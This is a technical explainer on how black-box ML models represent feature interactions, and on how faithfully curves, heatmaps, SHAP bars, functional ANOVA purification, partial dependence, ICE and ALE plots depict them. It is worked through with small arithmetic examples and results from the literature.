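# Visual explanations of feature interactions in black-box models, and whether they are faithful

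## What it means for inputs to interact in a trained model

A machine-learning model is a function, fitted to past data, that takes several inputs and returns an output such as a price, a probability or a class. Each input is a feature, such as a column of a table, a word in a sentence or a patch of an image. In many models the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, which statisticians call an interaction. Analysts draw interactions as curves, heatmaps and networks of dots and lines, mostly because nobody can read them directly from a model with as many internal parts as a large neural network. They usually treat the model as a black box, which means they change the inputs, record what happens to the output and build the picture from those records. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) defends this approach because it keeps the explanation separate from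 the model. The term "black box" describes how someone examines a model, so it applies even when the code is open to view.

Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, trace the idea of interaction to nineteenth-century crop research at Rothamsted in England, where John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert ran experiments that covered every combination of conditions. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that only designs of this kind yield information about interactions. Trained models are easier to study than crops because the analyst can try any combination of inputs without waiting for a harvest.

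### A worked example

Take the function f(x, y) = x + y + xy, which Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025), in *FINCH*, use to motivate a tool for drawing interactions. At (0, 0) the output is 0. Raising x alone to 1 gives an output of 1, and so does raising y alone. Raising both gives 3. The two separate changes explain 2 of that rise, which leaves 1 unexplained:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1

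The terms x and y are main effects, each of which depends on one feature alone. The term xy is the interaction, which cannot be written as a function of x plus a function of y. Because of the interaction, raising x from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the output when y is 1, but only 1 when y is 0. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) defines two variables as interacting if the change in output from changing one depends on the value of the other. An analyst therefore has to consider the two together, according to *Function Trees* (2024).

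The four inputs are the corners of a rectangle. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) interpret the size of the leftover as a measure of how far the four outputs are from lying on a plane. A leftover of zero shows only that the features don't interact across those four points; the function is additive in the two features if the leftover is zero on every rectangle. If the model has more than two features, the analyst also has to fix the others at some values, and the leftover may change with those values.

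As the rectangle shrinks, the leftover divided by the rectangle's area approaches the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x∂y. For smooth functions, the features interact exactly when this derivative is nonzero somewhere, so the two tests are equivalent. In the example, the slope in x is 1 + y, so the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. The 2008 paper averages the square of the derivative over the inputs so that positive and negative values cannot cancel, and it uses finite differences for categorical features.

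Many neural networks, however, are not smooth because they use the ReLU function, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Tsang and colleagues note in their survey that the derivative test does not apply to these networks. For example, the surface of ReLU(x + y) consists of two flat pieces meeting at a crease, so the mixed derivative is zero on both pieces and undefined on the crease. Yet the four corners with x and y at −1 or 1 give 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. The four queries are therefore safer than the derivative test for black-box models.

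Larger groups of features can also interact. Three features interact when the model's response cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of the three. Every pair among them then interacts too. In text, the standard example of an interacting pair is "not good", where "not" reverses the sentiment of "good". In a photograph, patches showing a dog's ears, nose and eyes can jointly support the label "dog". Ten features form 45 pairs and 120 triples, and a heatmap can show only one pair.

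Even in the small example, the split between main effects and interaction depends on the starting point. Moving from (1, 1) to (2, 2) raises the output by 5, and the separate changes explain 4 of that. The leftover is 1, as before, but the main effects now make up a larger share of the increase. Functional ANOVA, a standard way of dividing a function into main effects and interactions, gives a unique answer only after someone has chosen how to weight the inputs.

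### Interaction, correlation and joint cause

An interaction between features is a property of the model. Readers easily confuse it with correlation, a property of the data in which two features' values tend to rise or fall together, and with joint causation in the world, where the effect of one cause on an outcome depends on another cause. Each of the three can occur without the others.

A simulation by Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, comes close to a pure case of interactions that exist in a model but not in the data or the world. They generated 20 independent random features and a target unrelated to any of them, then fitted a boosted-tree model with default settings. The best possible prediction was a constant, but the model overfitted the small sample and relied on the features anyway. Molnar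 and colleagues measured reliance on single features only, but trees of this kind split on several features in succession, so the fitted function almost certainly contains interactions as well.

Inputs can be correlated without interacting in the model. Suppose buyers in a town pay a fixed sum per square metre and a fixed sum per room. Floor area and room count rise together, but a model that learns both sums correctly is additive. Inputs can also cause an outcome jointly without being correlated or interacting in the model. Sugar and stirring, for example, each do little to sweeten coffee without the other. An experimenter who decides on each by a separate coin toss removes the correlation between them. Suppose she scores sweetness as 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, then fits a linear model without a product term. The best fit predicts −0.25 with neither, 0.25 with either one alone,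 and 0.75 with both. The leftover for this model is exactly zero, although in the coffee it is 1.

In practice, the three are often mixed together. When two features are nearly identical, x₁² and x₁x₂ have nearly the same value, so a learning algorithm can fit the data about equally well with either. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* warns that even a highly accurate model can therefore contain strong interactions that the true relationship lacks. Causes are even harder to recover. Molnar and colleagues fitted a linear model to simulated data in which three of the five features did not cause the target. All five received coefficients of about the same size.

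### What one bar per feature leaves out

A common way to explain a prediction is a chart with one bar per feature. In the SHAP method, the length of each bar is a Shapley value, which is the feature's contribution averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added. For f(x, y) = x + y + xy at (1, 1), measured from (0, 0), x contributes 1 if added first and 2 if added second, for an average of 1.5. The same is true of y. The function 1.5x + 1.5y produces the same two bars but has no interaction. Someone relying on the bars would expect the output to fall from 3 to 1.5 when y returns to 0, but it falls to 1.

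The even split is a general property. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the Shapley value as dividing each interaction equally among its features, and Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, prove a version of this for the common form of SHAP that varies features independently of one another. They also show that a feature's share of an interaction can cancel its main effect, using the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both features are standardised and have a correlation of 0.3. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the main effect of x₁ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4. These sum to zero, so the bar for x₁ has no length, even though raising x₁ by one unit would lower the output by 0.4.

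Charts of feature importance, which rank features by how much they help prediction over a whole dataset, have a related problem. Their single score per feature doesn't separate how useful a feature is alone, how useful it is in combination with others, and whether others can replace it. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, give the example of predicting house prices. Longitude and latitude are of limited use alone but valuable in combination with the other features, because the two together give the location. Proximity to the ocean is useful alone, but the coordinates can replace it.

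Knowing the score of every subset of features may not be enough to detect an interaction. König and colleagues compare two data sources. In the first, the features are independent and the target is X₁ + X₂. In the second, the features have a correlation of 0.5 and the target is X₁ + X₂ + √6·X₁X₂. In both, each feature alone explains half of the variance and the pair explains all of it, because in the second source the gain from the interaction exactly offsets the overlap between the features. An analyst could not tell from these scores which source has the interaction.

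### Local and global

An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The two can disagree because features interact. In another simulation by Molnar and colleagues, the target falls by 6 for each unit of X₂ when a third feature, X₃, is negative, and rises by 6 otherwise. They fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and plotted its average response to X₂. The average curve was nearly flat, while the curves for individual cases ran steeply up or down. Someone who saw only the average curve would conclude that X₂ hardly matters, and someone who saw only one case's curve would not know that about half of the others go the opposite way. Kleinau and colleagues show a milder example with bicycle rentals, where the overall curve peaks at rush hour but the weekend curve does not.

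### The choices behind a display

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts many explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they analyse (such as the probability of a class or the prediction error) and how they summarise each feature's influence. How the result is drawn matters just as much for a picture, but is not one of these criteria. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) treat the form users see as a separate design decision, linked to the algorithms that can produce it. They discussed twelve such forms with 32 laypeople. For displays of interactions, it helps to separate which inputs the analyst queries the model on, how the analyst summarises the outputs and how the summary is drawn. The function x + y + xy is enough to show that each can change the picture.

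When the function is queried at 0 and 1, the interaction accounts for a third of the total rise. When the same function is queried at 0 and 10, the interaction accounts for 100 out of 120, or five sixths. The choice of queries also determines whether the inputs make sense. For example, changing only the month in the bicycle data can pair July with winter.

Suppose that y is −2 in half of the cases and 0 in the rest, and that the output falls as x increases in one half and rises at the same rate in the other. Plotting the halves separately gives two crossing lines, while averaging them gives a horizontal line at −1.

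A plot can still hide information that the summary kept. If the four outputs 0, 1, 1 and 3 are plotted as two lines, the lines have visibly different slopes. A heatmap with a colour scale from 0 to 100 shows the same outputs as four nearly identical squares. A network plot shows only a single line between two dots. The line's thickness represents the leftover of 1, so a reader can't recover the shape of the response from it.

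### Faithful, plausible, useful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. Usefulness is how much it helps someone with a task, such as spotting the model's mistakes. The first two terms follow *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) similarly separates the accuracy of an interpretation from its relevance to an audience.

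Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. There is also experimental evidence for a gap between plausibility and faithfulness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods meant to steer models away from a planted shortcut. Two methods improved the plausibility of explanations more consistently than their fidelity, a measure of faithfulness based on altering the input. A third could make the model more robust while reducing fidelity.

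A reviewer needs the distinction because a picture that matches expectations is evidence about the model only if it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who mistakes a plausible explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's actual reasoning, and they suggest this may be the worst case. A reviewer can also make the opposite error. Molnar and colleagues fitted a model to noise, and a faithful picture of that model would look absurd. A reviewer who rejected the picture for that reason would lose the evidence that the model is bad.

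*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) lists ordinary settings where faithful explanations matter, including a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a developer looking for the source of an error. It also cites United States law, which requires lenders to state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a lender's model penalises a short credit history only when the applicant also has large debts. A notice that listed the short history and the debts as separate reasons would seem sensible, but the applicant could not learn from it that paying off the debts would remove both penalties.

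## Why one model can be drawn with different interactions

Suppose the lender in the last example deducts one unit from an applicant's score when the applicant has both a short credit history and large debts. If x₁ = 1 means a short history and x₂ = 1 means large debts, the penalty is x₁ AND x₂, which equals 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. An analyst can show this rule with one chart for each feature and one table for the pair in several ways, each of which reproduces the penalty exactly.

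The obvious way leaves both charts flat and puts an AND table in the pair's panel. Another way charges one unit for the short history and one for the debts, then refunds one unit to anyone who has at least one of the two. The pair's panel then holds an OR table with a minus sign. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, add a centred version:

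0.25 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) − 0.25·XOR

Here XOR is +1 when the two inputs differ and −1 when they match. All three versions agree on all four input pairs:

| x₁, x₂ | AND table only | Main effects minus OR | Centred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
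| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 |

Someone who looks only at the chart for credit history would conclude from the AND version that a short history has no effect by itself, and from the OR version that it changes the prediction by a full unit. Each version is accurate as a whole, and they seem to contradict each other only when someone reads one panel without the others. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that the predictions do not determine how the model is split into parts. An analyst can add any function of x₁ to the chart for x₁ and subtract the same function from the pair's table without changing any prediction.

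The centred version of OR is 0.75 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) + 0.25·XOR. It has the same main effects as AND, and an interaction of the same size but opposite sign. Lengerich and colleagues call the two interactions identical, which is true of the pattern, but the colours on a heatmap would swap. The sign is informative, because the leftover from the four queries is 1 for AND and −1 for OR however the terms are rearranged. Any function of a single feature cancels out of that leftover.

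### Shifting the origin

Numerical features have the same problem. The function x + y + xy seems to have two main effects of equal strength and an interaction. Written as (x + 1)(y + 1) − 1, it seems to have no main effects. *SCAN* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) gives a third form, −x + y + x(y + 2), in which the main effect of x has changed sign.

Lengerich and colleagues write the general rule for a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁x₂. For any numbers α and β, the same function equals

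(a − dαβ) + (b + dβ)x₁ + (c + dα)x₂ + d(x₁ − α)(x₂ − β)

The coefficient of x₁ is now b + dβ, which is the slope of the function in x₁ when x₂ equals β. Each choice of origin therefore gives a correct slope, but at a different value of x₂. In x + y + xy, the slope in x is 1 when y is 0, 0 when y is −1, and −1 when y is −2. The interaction coefficient d is the same for every origin.

Even with centred data, one model can be drawn with different interactions if its features are correlated. Suppose both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.25. For the product term to average zero over the data, αβ must equal −0.25, which is true of many pairs of values. With α = 0.5 and β = −0.5, the slopes for x and y in the example are 0.5 and 1.5. Swapping α and β swaps the slopes, so two analysts who both centred every term could disagree about which feature matters more.

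### Models made of curves and heatmaps

Some models consist entirely of parts that an analyst can draw. A GA²M, or generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, has the form

g(prediction) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where each fᵢ is a curve, each fᵢⱼ is a heatmap, and g is a link function that sets the scale on which the parts add up, such as log-odds for a probability. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* is a GA²M built from boosted trees. Drawing such a model requires no approximation, though whether people can read dozens of its heatmaps is another question. The drawing can be exact and still be one of many.

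The training procedure determines which version the analyst gets. The Explainable Boosting Machine fits the curves first and then fits heatmaps to what remains, so most of the value ends up in the curves. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) shows that any ensemble of trees with at most two levels of splits can also be written as curves and heatmaps. Leaves that depend on one feature go into the curves, and leaves that depend on two go into the heatmaps. But ordinary boosting chooses splits greedily, without prioritizing curves, so much of a feature's own effect may end up in its heatmaps.

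*BAM* (Koike, 2026) builds a GA²M only from two-feature components, each shaped like a single hill or valley. A model of survival on the Titanic has three such components: sex with class, age with class, and sex with the number of siblings or spouses aboard. The advantage of being a woman is spread over the two components that include sex, and neither separates it from the interaction between sex and the other feature. The fixed shape limits how much value can move between components, but Koike leaves identifiability to future work.

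### Functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA removes the ambiguity by adding conditions on the parts. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, trace it to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948 on independent variables, which Charles Stone and Giles Hooker later extended to dependent ones. For two features the decomposition is

f(x, y) = f₀ + f₁(x) + f₂(y) + f₁₂(x, y)

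The main effect f₁ must average zero over x, and f₂ must average zero over y. The interaction f₁₂ must average zero over x for every value of y, and over y for every value of x, so every row and every column of its heatmap averages zero. With more features, each component must average zero over each of its own features. If the features are correlated, the averages need weights that reflect which combinations occur together, and *SAILS* (2026) gives the joint density of the data as an example.

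These conditions leave nothing in the interaction that a function of one feature could represent. They also give the interaction the smallest possible variance, since the main effects take everything they can. For x + y + xy with both features spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, Park and colleagues obtain

5/4 + (3/2)(x − 1/2) + (3/2)(y − 1/2) + (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2)

They get the same result when they start from −x + y + x(y + 2), so the two contradictory formulas produce the same picture.

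The arbitrary origin remains, however. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) defines a version that puts all the weight on one reference point, or baseline. Choosing an origin is therefore the same as choosing an extreme weighting. For this function, the interaction is (x − b₁)(y − b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the coordinates of the baseline. A baseline of (−1, −1) again removes both main effects.

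### Purification, step by step

Lengerich and colleagues call an interaction that satisfies the zero-mean conditions "pure", and they give an algorithm that purifies any model made of piecewise-constant tables, as tree models are. To follow it, raise the lender's penalty to 8 points and begin with the whole penalty in the pair's table:

| | Small debts | Large debts | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
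| Long history | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short history | 0 | 8 | 4 |

The algorithm subtracts each row's mean from that row and adds it to the main effect of credit history, which becomes 0 for a long history and 4 for a short one. The table now reads 0, 0 in the top row and −4, 4 in the bottom row. Its columns average −2 and 2. The algorithm subtracts these means too and adds them to the main effect of debts:

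| | Small debts | Large debts |
|---|---|---|
| Long history | 2 | −2 |
| Short history | −2 | 2 |

Every row and column now averages zero. The main effect of history still averages 2, so the algorithm moves 2 into the constant, leaving a main effect of −2 for a long history and 2 for a short one. An applicant with a short history and large debts gets 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. With small debts, the same applicant gets 2 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 0. The result is the centred AND from the start of this section, multiplied by 8.

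With equal weights, one pass is enough. But if 40 of 100 applicants have a long history and small debts, 40 have a short history and large debts, and 10 are in each of the other two cells, the means must be weighted by these counts. Subtracting the column means then shifts the row means away from zero, to 0.77 and −0.77 after the first pass, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the remaining means are negligible. In this example, each further pass removes 64% of what is left. More strongly correlated features would need more passes, although Lengerich and colleagues found that nearly all of the value moved in the first iteration on tables with randomly generated entries and weights.

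For models with larger groups of interacting features, the algorithm starts with the largest groups. It moves value from three-feature tables into two-feature tables, then into curves, and finally into the constant.

The weights affect both the result and the number of passes. The next table gives the purified parts for three populations of applicants. In the middle population, half have a short history, one in ten has large debts, and the two traits are independent. The last column uses the 100 applicants just described.

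| Part of the picture | Equal weights | Large debts rare | Short history and large debts usually together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Short history compared with long | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Large debts compared with small | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Interaction: short history, large debts | 2 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Interaction: short history, small debts | −2 | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| Interaction: long history, large debts | −2 | −3.6 | −3.2 |
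| Interaction: long history, small debts | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

All three columns describe the same model, with identical predictions. Where large debts are rare, a short history seems to matter a fifth as much as debts, because few applicants with short histories incur the penalty. Where the two usually occur together, the cell where the whole penalty applies has one of the palest colours on the heatmap. The leftover across the four interaction cells is 8 in every column.

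### How pictures of real models changed

Lengerich and colleagues applied purification to models of three real datasets. They compared Explainable Boosting Machines with boosted trees of one or two levels, using three weightings: uniform, training-data frequencies, and a mixture of both.

One dataset came from COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The researchers trained models to predict both actual reoffending and the COMPAS score. Many main effects in the one-level trees, which cannot represent interactions, had the opposite sign to those in the other models. Purifying the two-level trees brought their main effects much closer to those of the other models, but the strength of the effects still varied considerably with the weighting. The paper contradicts itself on whether the weighting also occasionally reversed signs, which is a serious gap for an audit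 of racial bias.

For house prices in California, the unpurified heatmap of latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, which the researchers attribute to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. Purification removed these high values from the heatmap. The model's predictions for the ocean did not change, because purification only moved value into the curves for latitude and longitude. The purified map looks more sensible, but that alone is not evidence that it is more faithful.

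The third set of models predicted deaths in intensive care. In the Explainable Boosting Machine, purification made almost no visible difference to the curve for age. But it changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appears in many interactions, and the curve's shape near a value of 50 depended on the weighting. So fitting the curves first reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals, because they now showed jaggedness that was already in the heatmaps but harder to notice there.

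Purification can also change the conclusion of an experiment. Earlier work had tested whether random forests detect interactions between genetic variants, using simulated data with supposedly different kinds of interaction, and the results were discouraging. Lengerich and colleagues purified the formulas behind the simulations and found that the interactions all had the same strength, but the main effects were three times as strong in the "synergistic" formula as in the "interaction only" formula. They concluded that the forests could find interactions, and found them more easily between variants with strong main effects.

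### Whether the purified picture is the true one

Lengerich and colleagues argue that the correct weighting is the true distribution of the data, which an analyst seldom knows. Ferrere and colleagues prefer the frequencies in the dataset because the model was never exposed to the true distribution. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) also uses these frequencies. Park and colleagues treat the features as independent and multiply their separate distributions. Yang and colleagues describe a simple average over cells and offer a weighted one for uneven data. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, notes that a joint distribution is very hard to estimate with more than a few features, and proposes a method for tree ensembles that works directly from a sample.

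Using the true distribution is reasonable if the reader wants to know how the model behaves on the cases it usually receives. But the purified picture depends on the distribution as well as the model, so it would change if the lender opened a branch in a district where large debts are common, even if the model stayed the same. An analyst with several plausible distributions has several decompositions to choose from, as *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) describes. A reviewer looking for harmful behaviour in rare groups might have good reason to prefer equal weights, which stop common cases from dominating the averages. Either choice is defensible if the analyst states and justifies it.

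With three or more features, the weighting can even determine whether a pair seems to interact. For example, if the model is the product xyz and the features are independent, the purified interaction between x and y is the mean of z multiplied by (x − mean of x)(y − mean of y). The heatmap for x and y shows a clear pattern if z averages 1 but is blank if z averages 0, which leaves the whole interaction in the three-way term.

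Hiabu and colleagues propose an alternative to the zero-mean conditions that also gives a unique answer. Under their rule, each main effect is, up to a constant, the model's average output as that feature varies while the others keep their values from the data. The two rules agree for independent features but not for correlated ones. Consider the product xy when both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Hiabu's rule gives flat main effects, because changing x alone raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others, and these changes cancel. Functional ANOVA gives each feature a U-shaped main effect, 0.4(x² − 1) for x, because y tends to resemble x in the data, so xy tends to resemble x². Bénard notes that correlation introduces such main effects into a pure product. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should follow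 the data in this way or only the model.

Whether a model shows an interaction also depends on the output scale. Lengerich and colleagues show that xy contains an interaction while log(xy), which equals log x + log y, does not. Many classifiers add up their parts on the log-odds scale, but an analyst can plot the same model's output as probabilities. Suppose the log-odds are −4 with neither of two symptoms, −2 with either one and 0 with both. Each symptom adds 2, so there is no interaction on that scale. The corresponding probabilities are about 2%, 12%, 12% and 50%. Each symptom alone adds about 10 percentage points, so the separate effects would give 22% with both symptoms, and the remaining 28 points appear as an interaction.

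Even a fixed weighting, rule and scale may not give a unique picture. For continuous features, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) cites results that guarantee uniqueness under mild conditions on the joint distribution. Ferrere and colleagues show that uniqueness can fail for categorical features when some combinations never occur. If two yes-or-no features always match in the data, an analyst can attribute the whole effect to either one. In a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, whose 22 features allow about 10¹⁴ combinations, main effects alone reproduced the model's outputs almost perfectly. The observed cases therefore do not require an interaction, but the model might not be additive on a new combination. Ferrere and colleagues resolve such ties by preferring the simplest decomposition, a convention that can hide an interaction completely. If no past applicant had both a short history and large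 debts, the lender's model would output zero on every case in the data and every panel would be blank, but the first applicant with both would still lose 8 points.

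## Curves and heatmaps that show the shape of an interaction

Analysts often plot a model's outputs directly, without first dividing the model into main effects and interactions. They vary one or two features, record the outputs, and average or group them. The function f = x₁·x₂ is enough to compare the resulting displays. Suppose x₁ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and x₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of x₁. The output rises with x₁ at a slope of 1 when x₂ is +1 and falls at the same rate when x₂ is −1. The function has no main effects, so a display that hides the interaction hides all the variation in the output.

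### Partial dependence

To draw a partial dependence (PD) curve, the analyst sets one feature to the same value v in all n cases, leaves the other features as they are in the data, and averages the outputs:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, other features of case i)

Repeating this for a grid of values and joining the averages gives the curve. In the example, half the cases give v and half give −v, so the average is zero for every v. The curve for x₁ is therefore a horizontal line, as it would be for a feature the model ignores. The curve for x₂ is flat too, because x₁ averages zero.

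A two-feature partial dependence (PD) heatmap fixes both features and averages the model's output over the rest. Here the function has only two features, so the heatmap reproduces it exactly. From left to right, the row for x₂ = +1 rises from −1 to 1, and the row for x₂ = −1 falls from 1 to −1.

The pattern is this clear only because the model has no main effects. If the model were 5x₁ + x₁x₂, one row would run from −6 to 6 and the other from −4 to 4. Both would darken in the same direction, and a reader would have to notice that one has slightly more contrast to see the interaction.

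### ICE curves

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) proposed drawing one curve per case instead of the average. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the output for one case changes as one feature varies and the others keep that case's values. The PD curve is the average of the ICE curves. In the example, every ICE curve for x₁ lies on one of two lines that cross in an X.

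With x₂ on the horizontal axis, the same function gives each case a line from −x₁ to x₁, and together the lines fan out over every slope between −1 and 1. The analyst's choice of feature for the horizontal axis therefore determines whether the interaction appears as two groups or as a continuous spread.

Parallel curves mean that the feature does not interact with any other over the values plotted, while curves that diverge or cross mean that it does. Differences in height can make slopes hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues offer two variants. A centred ICE plot subtracts each curve's value at a chosen point, usually the feature's minimum or maximum. When centred at x₁ = −1, the example's curves reach 2 and −2 at the right edge. A derivative ICE plot shows the curves' slopes, here two horizontal lines at 1 and −1, with their standard deviation underneath. In a model of Boston house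 prices, this plot showed that the age of homes had almost no effect below about 60 but above that raised the prediction in some places and lowered it in others.

Goldstein and colleagues also modelled a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The PD plot for treatment was flat, but the centred ICE curves ranged from about −3 to +3 points on a standard depression scale, a clinically important difference. Colouring the curves by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

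The colouring required a guess, because ICE curves don't identify the other feature in the interaction. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) shows a right and a wrong guess for a function in which x₁ interacts only with x₂. The curves for x₁ show an orderly pattern when coloured by x₂ but a jumble when coloured by x₄.

When many cases are plotted, the ICE curves also overlap in what *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls a "spaghetti plot". Parallel curves are good evidence that the model is additive in the plotted feature, so the paper goes too far in objecting that ICE curves do not indicate whether a function is additive or multiplicative. But when the curves are not parallel, a reader can seldom work out the form of the interaction from them.

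*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that differences between curves can come from noise or overfitting. Such differences still belong to the model, and Goldstein and colleagues devised a visual test to check whether they also exist outside it. They fit an additive model, generate 19 artificial datasets from it, train the original type of model on each, and hide the real ICE plot among the 19 new ones. A viewer who guesses has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. The plot from the depression trial stood out clearly, but a plot of how acidity affects ratings of white wine was easy to confuse with one of the artificial plots.

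### Accumulated local effects

PD and ICE can query a model on combinations of values that never occur together. To avoid this, Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), which uses only small changes to real cases. The analyst divides the feature's range into intervals, usually with equal numbers of cases. For each case, the analyst moves the feature to the upper and lower edges of the case's own interval and takes the difference between the two outputs. The curve adds up the average differences from left to right:

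ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, others of case i) − f(zₖ₋₁, others of case i)] − constant

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one containing v, and the inner sum over the nₖ cases in interval k, whose edges are zₖ₋₁ and zₖ. The constant makes the curve average zero.

In the example, an interval of width 0.1 gives differences of 0.1 and −0.1 in equal numbers. These average to zero, so the ALE curve is flat, like the PD curve. The curves differ if the features are related. Suppose x₂ has the same sign as x₁ in nine cases out of ten. The average slope is then 0.8 where x₁ is positive and −0.8 where it is negative, so the ALE curve is a V. The PD curve stays flat, and neither curve shows the switch.

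For the earlier product of two normal features with a correlation of 0.5, Apley's formula gives a U-shaped ALE main effect, 0.5(x₁² − 1), while PD again gives a flat line. Apley considers the choice between PD and ALE largely academic here, because nobody should interpret main effects alone when the interaction is strong. The V supports this view, since it accurately shows an average that hides two opposite effects. The spread of the differences within each interval would reveal the problem, and *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) notes that a variant called RHALE displays this spread.

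Second-order ALE applies the same idea to two features. The analyst lays a grid over them and, for each case, computes the leftover across the four corners of its grid cell, which is the calculation used to define an interaction at the start. The analyst averages the leftovers within each cell, adds them up across the grid, and removes the main effects from the result. For x₁·x₂, each interval of width 0.1 contributes a leftover of 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2:

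| Stage | Row x₂ = +1 | Row x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the leftovers from the left | 2x₁ + 2 | 0 |
| Subtract the main effect of x₁, which is x₁ + 1 | x₁ + 1 | −x₁ − 1 |
| Subtract the main effect of x₂, which is 2 in one row and 0 in the other | x₁ − 1 | −x₁ − 1 |
| Add 1 so that the heatmap averages zero | x₁ | −x₁ |

The final heatmap is exactly x₁·x₂, and it would be the same for 5x₁ + x₁x₂, so the interaction is easier to see than in a PD heatmap. But the colours no longer represent predictions. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the model 5x₁ + x₁x₂ outputs 4, near the top of its range, but the cell has the lowest value on the heatmap. *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) correctly interprets a cell as the amount by which the combined effect of two features exceeds the sum of their main effects.

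ALE also takes less computation than PD. With 50 grid values per feature, Apley calculates that PD needs 25 times as many model evaluations as ALE for a curve and 625 times as many for a heatmap. The analyst must choose a pair of features before making either heatmap.

### Grouping cases whose curves look alike

Regional plots are a compromise between one average curve and hundreds of individual ones. They group cases with similar ICE curves, draw one average curve per group, and label each group with a rule such as "weekends". For x₁·x₂, two groups are enough, one for each value of x₂.

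VINE (Britton, 2019) forms the groups by clustering curves with similar slopes. Britton chose slopes because comparing the curves' heights produced groups that were visibly wrong. For each cluster, the algorithm fits a decision tree with a single split to find the rule that best separates the cluster's cases from all others. It then merges clusters whose rules are nearly the same.

In a model of bicycle rentals, VINE automatically separated weekends from working days in the plot for hour of day. Its plot for temperature showed that predicted rentals rose especially sharply on warm winter days. A company that saw only the PD curve might shrink its winter fleet and miss the demand on those days.

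To test VINE, Britton used the curves to reconstruct the model's predictions. For each feature, a program read one value off the appropriate curve, then added these values to the average prediction. VINE curves came closer to the model's predictions than PD curves on all three datasets, and closer than ICE curves on two. Britton suggests that averaging within clusters smooths out unstable curves. But adding ICE curves also counts each interaction more than once. At (1, 1) in the example, the case's two ICE curves each give 1, for a total of 2, but the output is 1. ICE curves can therefore score poorly on this test even when they are accurate.

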